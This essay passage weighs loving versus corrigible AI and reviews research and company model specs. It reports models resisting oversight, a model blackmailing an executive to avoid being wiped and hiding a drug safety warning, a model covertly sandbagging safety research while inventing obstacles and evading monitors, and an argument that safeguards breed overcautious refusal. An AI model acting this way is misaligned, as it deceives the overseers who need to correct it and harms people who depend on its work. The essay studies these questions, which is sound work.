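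A superintelligence that loved people wouldn't always do what they asked. In Prinzing's example, Bea wants a house by the sea, and Abe, who loves her, may decide not to give her one if he thinks it would be bad for her. The machine would love everyone equally, so it wouldn't help Abe ruin Bea after a quarrel. It could also let people with incompatible ideals live apart, with a hermit in a farming community and a hedge fund manager in a market economy. Prinzing expects such a machine to be very reluctant to impose a way of life on anyone, because autonomy is part of well-being.

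But if autonomy is only one part of well-being, enough of the other parts could outweigh it. The machine might conclude that twenty years without depression would be worth one forced operation. Prinzing could answer that loving someone also limits what one may do to them. Nobody could plausibly claim to love a man he had killed to give his organs to five others. Perhaps love rules out forced surgery as well, but loving families sometimes disagree about whether to have a relative treated against her will.

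Prinzing also considers a religious zealot who forcibly converts someone for that person's own good. Prinzing replies that the zealot is wrong about what is good for people, and that a superintelligence would know better. Ruth's safety then depends on the machine's theory of well-being, which she may reasonably disagree with. The machine would also need a view about who counts as a person. Prinzing notes that if it loved fetuses and animals too, it might stop people from having abortions and eating meat.

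Prinzing compares the machine to a father who sometimes steps back so that his daughter can struggle and grow. But a father can expect his daughter to become his equal, while Ruth would never become the machine's, so it might always have a reason to think it knew better. Prinzing also assumes that programmers have already found a way to give the machine the concept of love. He doesn't explain how they would check that it had acquired love and not just the ability to act lovingly while people were watching.

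### A machine with no other aims

Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposes nearly the opposite in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024). Researchers had often treated corrigibility as a restriction on a machine that also had other goals, but Harms would make it the only goal. The machine would regard itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to make sure the people responsible for it could understand it and fix its mistakes. It would help Ruth if those people asked it to, but it wouldn't have its own plans for her happiness.

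Much of the appeal is that a machine whose only goal is to be correctable has no other goal to defend against correction. Harms also hopes that small errors in training would shrink, because a nearly corrigible machine would help people find its remaining faults. A machine with nearly the right values might instead defend the part that was wrong.

Nobody has tested this hope on a superintelligence. The machine would also need to distinguish informing its operators from manipulating them, and that distinction is hard to define.

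The strongest objection is that such a machine serves whoever controls it. It would obey Ruth's refusal if she controlled it, but if a clinic controlled it and ordered it to operate on her, it would have no values of its own that would make it refuse. A government could use it against its citizens in the same way. Harms recognises this danger, but his proposal leaves it to people to choose trustworthy operators and restrain them.

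### Training virtuous and subordinate models

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models to have independent or obedient characters and compared them. They wrote three "constitutions" of ten principles each. The virtuous constitution, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, requires a model to judge every instruction for itself and to regard its own excellent reasoning as its ultimate good. The subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", requires a model to leave final ends to humans and to regard its dependence on them as good for it. The third is a generic set of rules about being helpful and harmless.

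The training used constitutional AI, in which a model answers a question and a model guided by the constitution criticises the answer and rewrites it. Further training teaches the model to answer like the rewritten version. When asked how to steal a wallet, both of Aristotle's characters refuse, one out of integrity and the other because theft doesn't serve humanity. Their answers differ much more on whether they would be happy for humans to monitor their every move.

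The researchers then asked the models whether they would say each of 779 statements. An answer counted as risky if the attitude behind it would make a superintelligence harder to control. The table shows the share of risky answers from models based on Mistral-7B, a small language model, after extra training on similar statements.

| Topic of the statements | Virtuous | Generic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
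| Independence from human oversight | 65.0% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| Avoiding human monitoring | 68.3% | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Acquiring power | 28.3% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Becoming more creative | 71.7% | 85.0% | 23.3% |
| All 13 topics | 53.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% |

The virtuous model stood out most for its support for independence from oversight. Its support for power was not significantly higher than the generic model's, and its support for becoming more creative, which the researchers also counted as a risk, was slightly lower. The overall figures therefore combine some worrying attitudes with some fairly harmless ones.

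The experiment's design also accounts for part of the result. Under the virtuous constitution, the model is supposed to judge instructions instead of obeying them, and the extra training taught it to apply this to statements like those in the test. Without that extra training, the figures were 48.8% for the virtuous model, 44.2% for the generic one and 21.8% for the subordinate one, and the difference between the first two could be due to chance. The evidence that subordinate training reduces these attitudes is therefore stronger than the evidence that virtuous training increases them.

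The effect of virtuous training also depends on what safety training the model has already had. Before any safety training, the Mistral model gave risky answers 64.7% of the time, so even the virtuous version was an improvement. But when the researchers gave further virtuous training to a model that already had generic safety training, its share of risky answers rose from 32.3% to 52.9%. Further subordinate training lowered it to 14.6%.

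The subordinate models, however, were more willing to help with harmful requests, including those involving weapons and cybercrime. The researchers found the same trade-off when they tested larger models as assistants in imaginary companies. The virtuous models more often resisted plans to replace them or supervise them more closely, while the subordinate models more often carried out orders that the company's own experts had called unlawful or unsafe. Del Pinal and colleagues explain that a model trained to comply against its own judgement will also tend to comply when a person in authority wants something harmful.

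Two printed examples from a "virtuous" model show that training on a description of good character doesn't guarantee good character. In one, an assistant called Alex, instructed to put business results above ethical concerns, learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. It sends him an anonymous threat to expose his affair unless he cancels. In the other, Alex works for a drug company whose chief medical officer has warned that about 3% of patients may suffer a serious reaction. It authorises the shipment and leaves her warning out of the material for the medical team. So the model blackmailed someone to save itself but raised no objection to an order that endangered patients. The researchers chose these examples to explain their scoring, so the examples don't show how common such behaviour was.

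The study tested only one kind of independence. Under its virtuous constitution, the machine helps others as a way to exercise its own excellence, whereas Prinzing's machine would care about people for their own sake. Del Pinal and colleagues also don't claim that virtuous machines would harm people. Such machines might let us flourish, but we would no longer have full control over whether we did.

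The paper adds a reason for independence based on the machines' own welfare. If future machines can have welfare, making them inherently subordinate could harm them. Whether they can is disputed, but anyone who thinks it possible has to weigh that harm against the safety of the people who depend on being able to correct them.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also give it values that cause trouble elsewhere. The forum post *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that”* (simeon_c, 2026) argues that safeguards strong enough to resist determined attackers can make a model "paranoid" about anything remotely connected with a forbidden subject. The argument is speculative and rests mainly on one incident. If it is right, designers can't add a few refusals to an obedient machine and expect it to stay obedient in every other respect.

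### What companies ask of their models

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to write to her clinic and cancel all her appointments. The chatbot predicts that this would be bad for her, but the decision is hers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published accounts of how they want their models to behave, and these combine independence and obedience in different ways.

Anthropic gives its model the most room for values of its own. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that they want Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". They worry that a model trained only to conform would have nothing else to restrain it if it stopped conforming, and that a model acting purely on its own judgement could impose its mistakes on the world. So they ask Claude to have good values, but to put a higher priority on not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI,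 because training might have given Claude bad values without Claude noticing.

Under the constitution, if a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Claude could therefore tell Ruth that it was worried and then write the letter. If it thought a task was seriously unethical, it could refuse as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Del Pinal and colleagues think their findings are relevant to Anthropic because the company encourages Claude to have a virtuous character. But the virtuous constitution in their experiment didn't prioritise human oversight, so they didn't test Anthropic's combination of virtue and oversight.

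OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal and not one it wanted its models to pursue on their own. Models should follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI and developers can limit what users may ask for. Within those limits, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify it ethically. OpenAI reasoned that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone else. By the same reasoning, the model should write Ruth's letter, whatever it thinks of her decision.

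OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five main values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

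Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that the model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. So the model could ask Ruth whether she wanted to wait until tomorrow, and if she didn't, it would write the letter. OpenAI's models may therefore use a person's idealised preferences to give advice, but not to overrule what the person actually decides.

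The revised Model Spec also asks the model to support correction and shutdown, and to tell people when it disagrees with their decisions. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He mainly complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed a section called "Love humanity" along with much of its guidance on style. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he writes, and Prinzing would presumably agree.

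Microsoft published a draft called the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If it could protect Ruth's health only by evading a restriction, it would have to leave her unprotected. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

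Anthropic and OpenAI would probably want much the same letter for Ruth. The difference between their approaches matters more when instructions give no clear answer or a model stops following them. In those cases, Anthropic hopes that good character would guide Claude, while OpenAI wants its models to look for the best account of what people intend. Microsoft's draft puts more weight on stopping. All three documents describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

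### Refusing openly

A week after the revision, OpenAI reported the kind of hidden disobedience that these rules are meant to prevent. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

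The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so the doubts may not fully explain the poor work. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

Some of the doubts were reasonable. The tasks included teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. When a model refuses openly, people can explain why the work matters, give it to someone else, or decide that the model has a point. But if it secretly does bad work, they think they have seen its best attempt and may abandon a good safety method.

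Suppose Ruth changes her mind and asks a machine that disapproves of the electrodes to find her a surgeon. If it refuses openly, she can ask somebody else. But if it deliberately searches badly and reports that no good surgeon is available, she may give up because she believes she has no choice. The machine would then have overruled her without giving her a chance to object.

A machine's own values could therefore have a limited role, letting it refuse to take part in something as long as it says so. Unlike Harms's machine, it would then give Ruth some protection if a clinic ordered it to operate on her by force. But if one superintelligence ran every hospital, even an open refusal to help Ruth would amount to a ban on the operation, because she would have no one else to ask.
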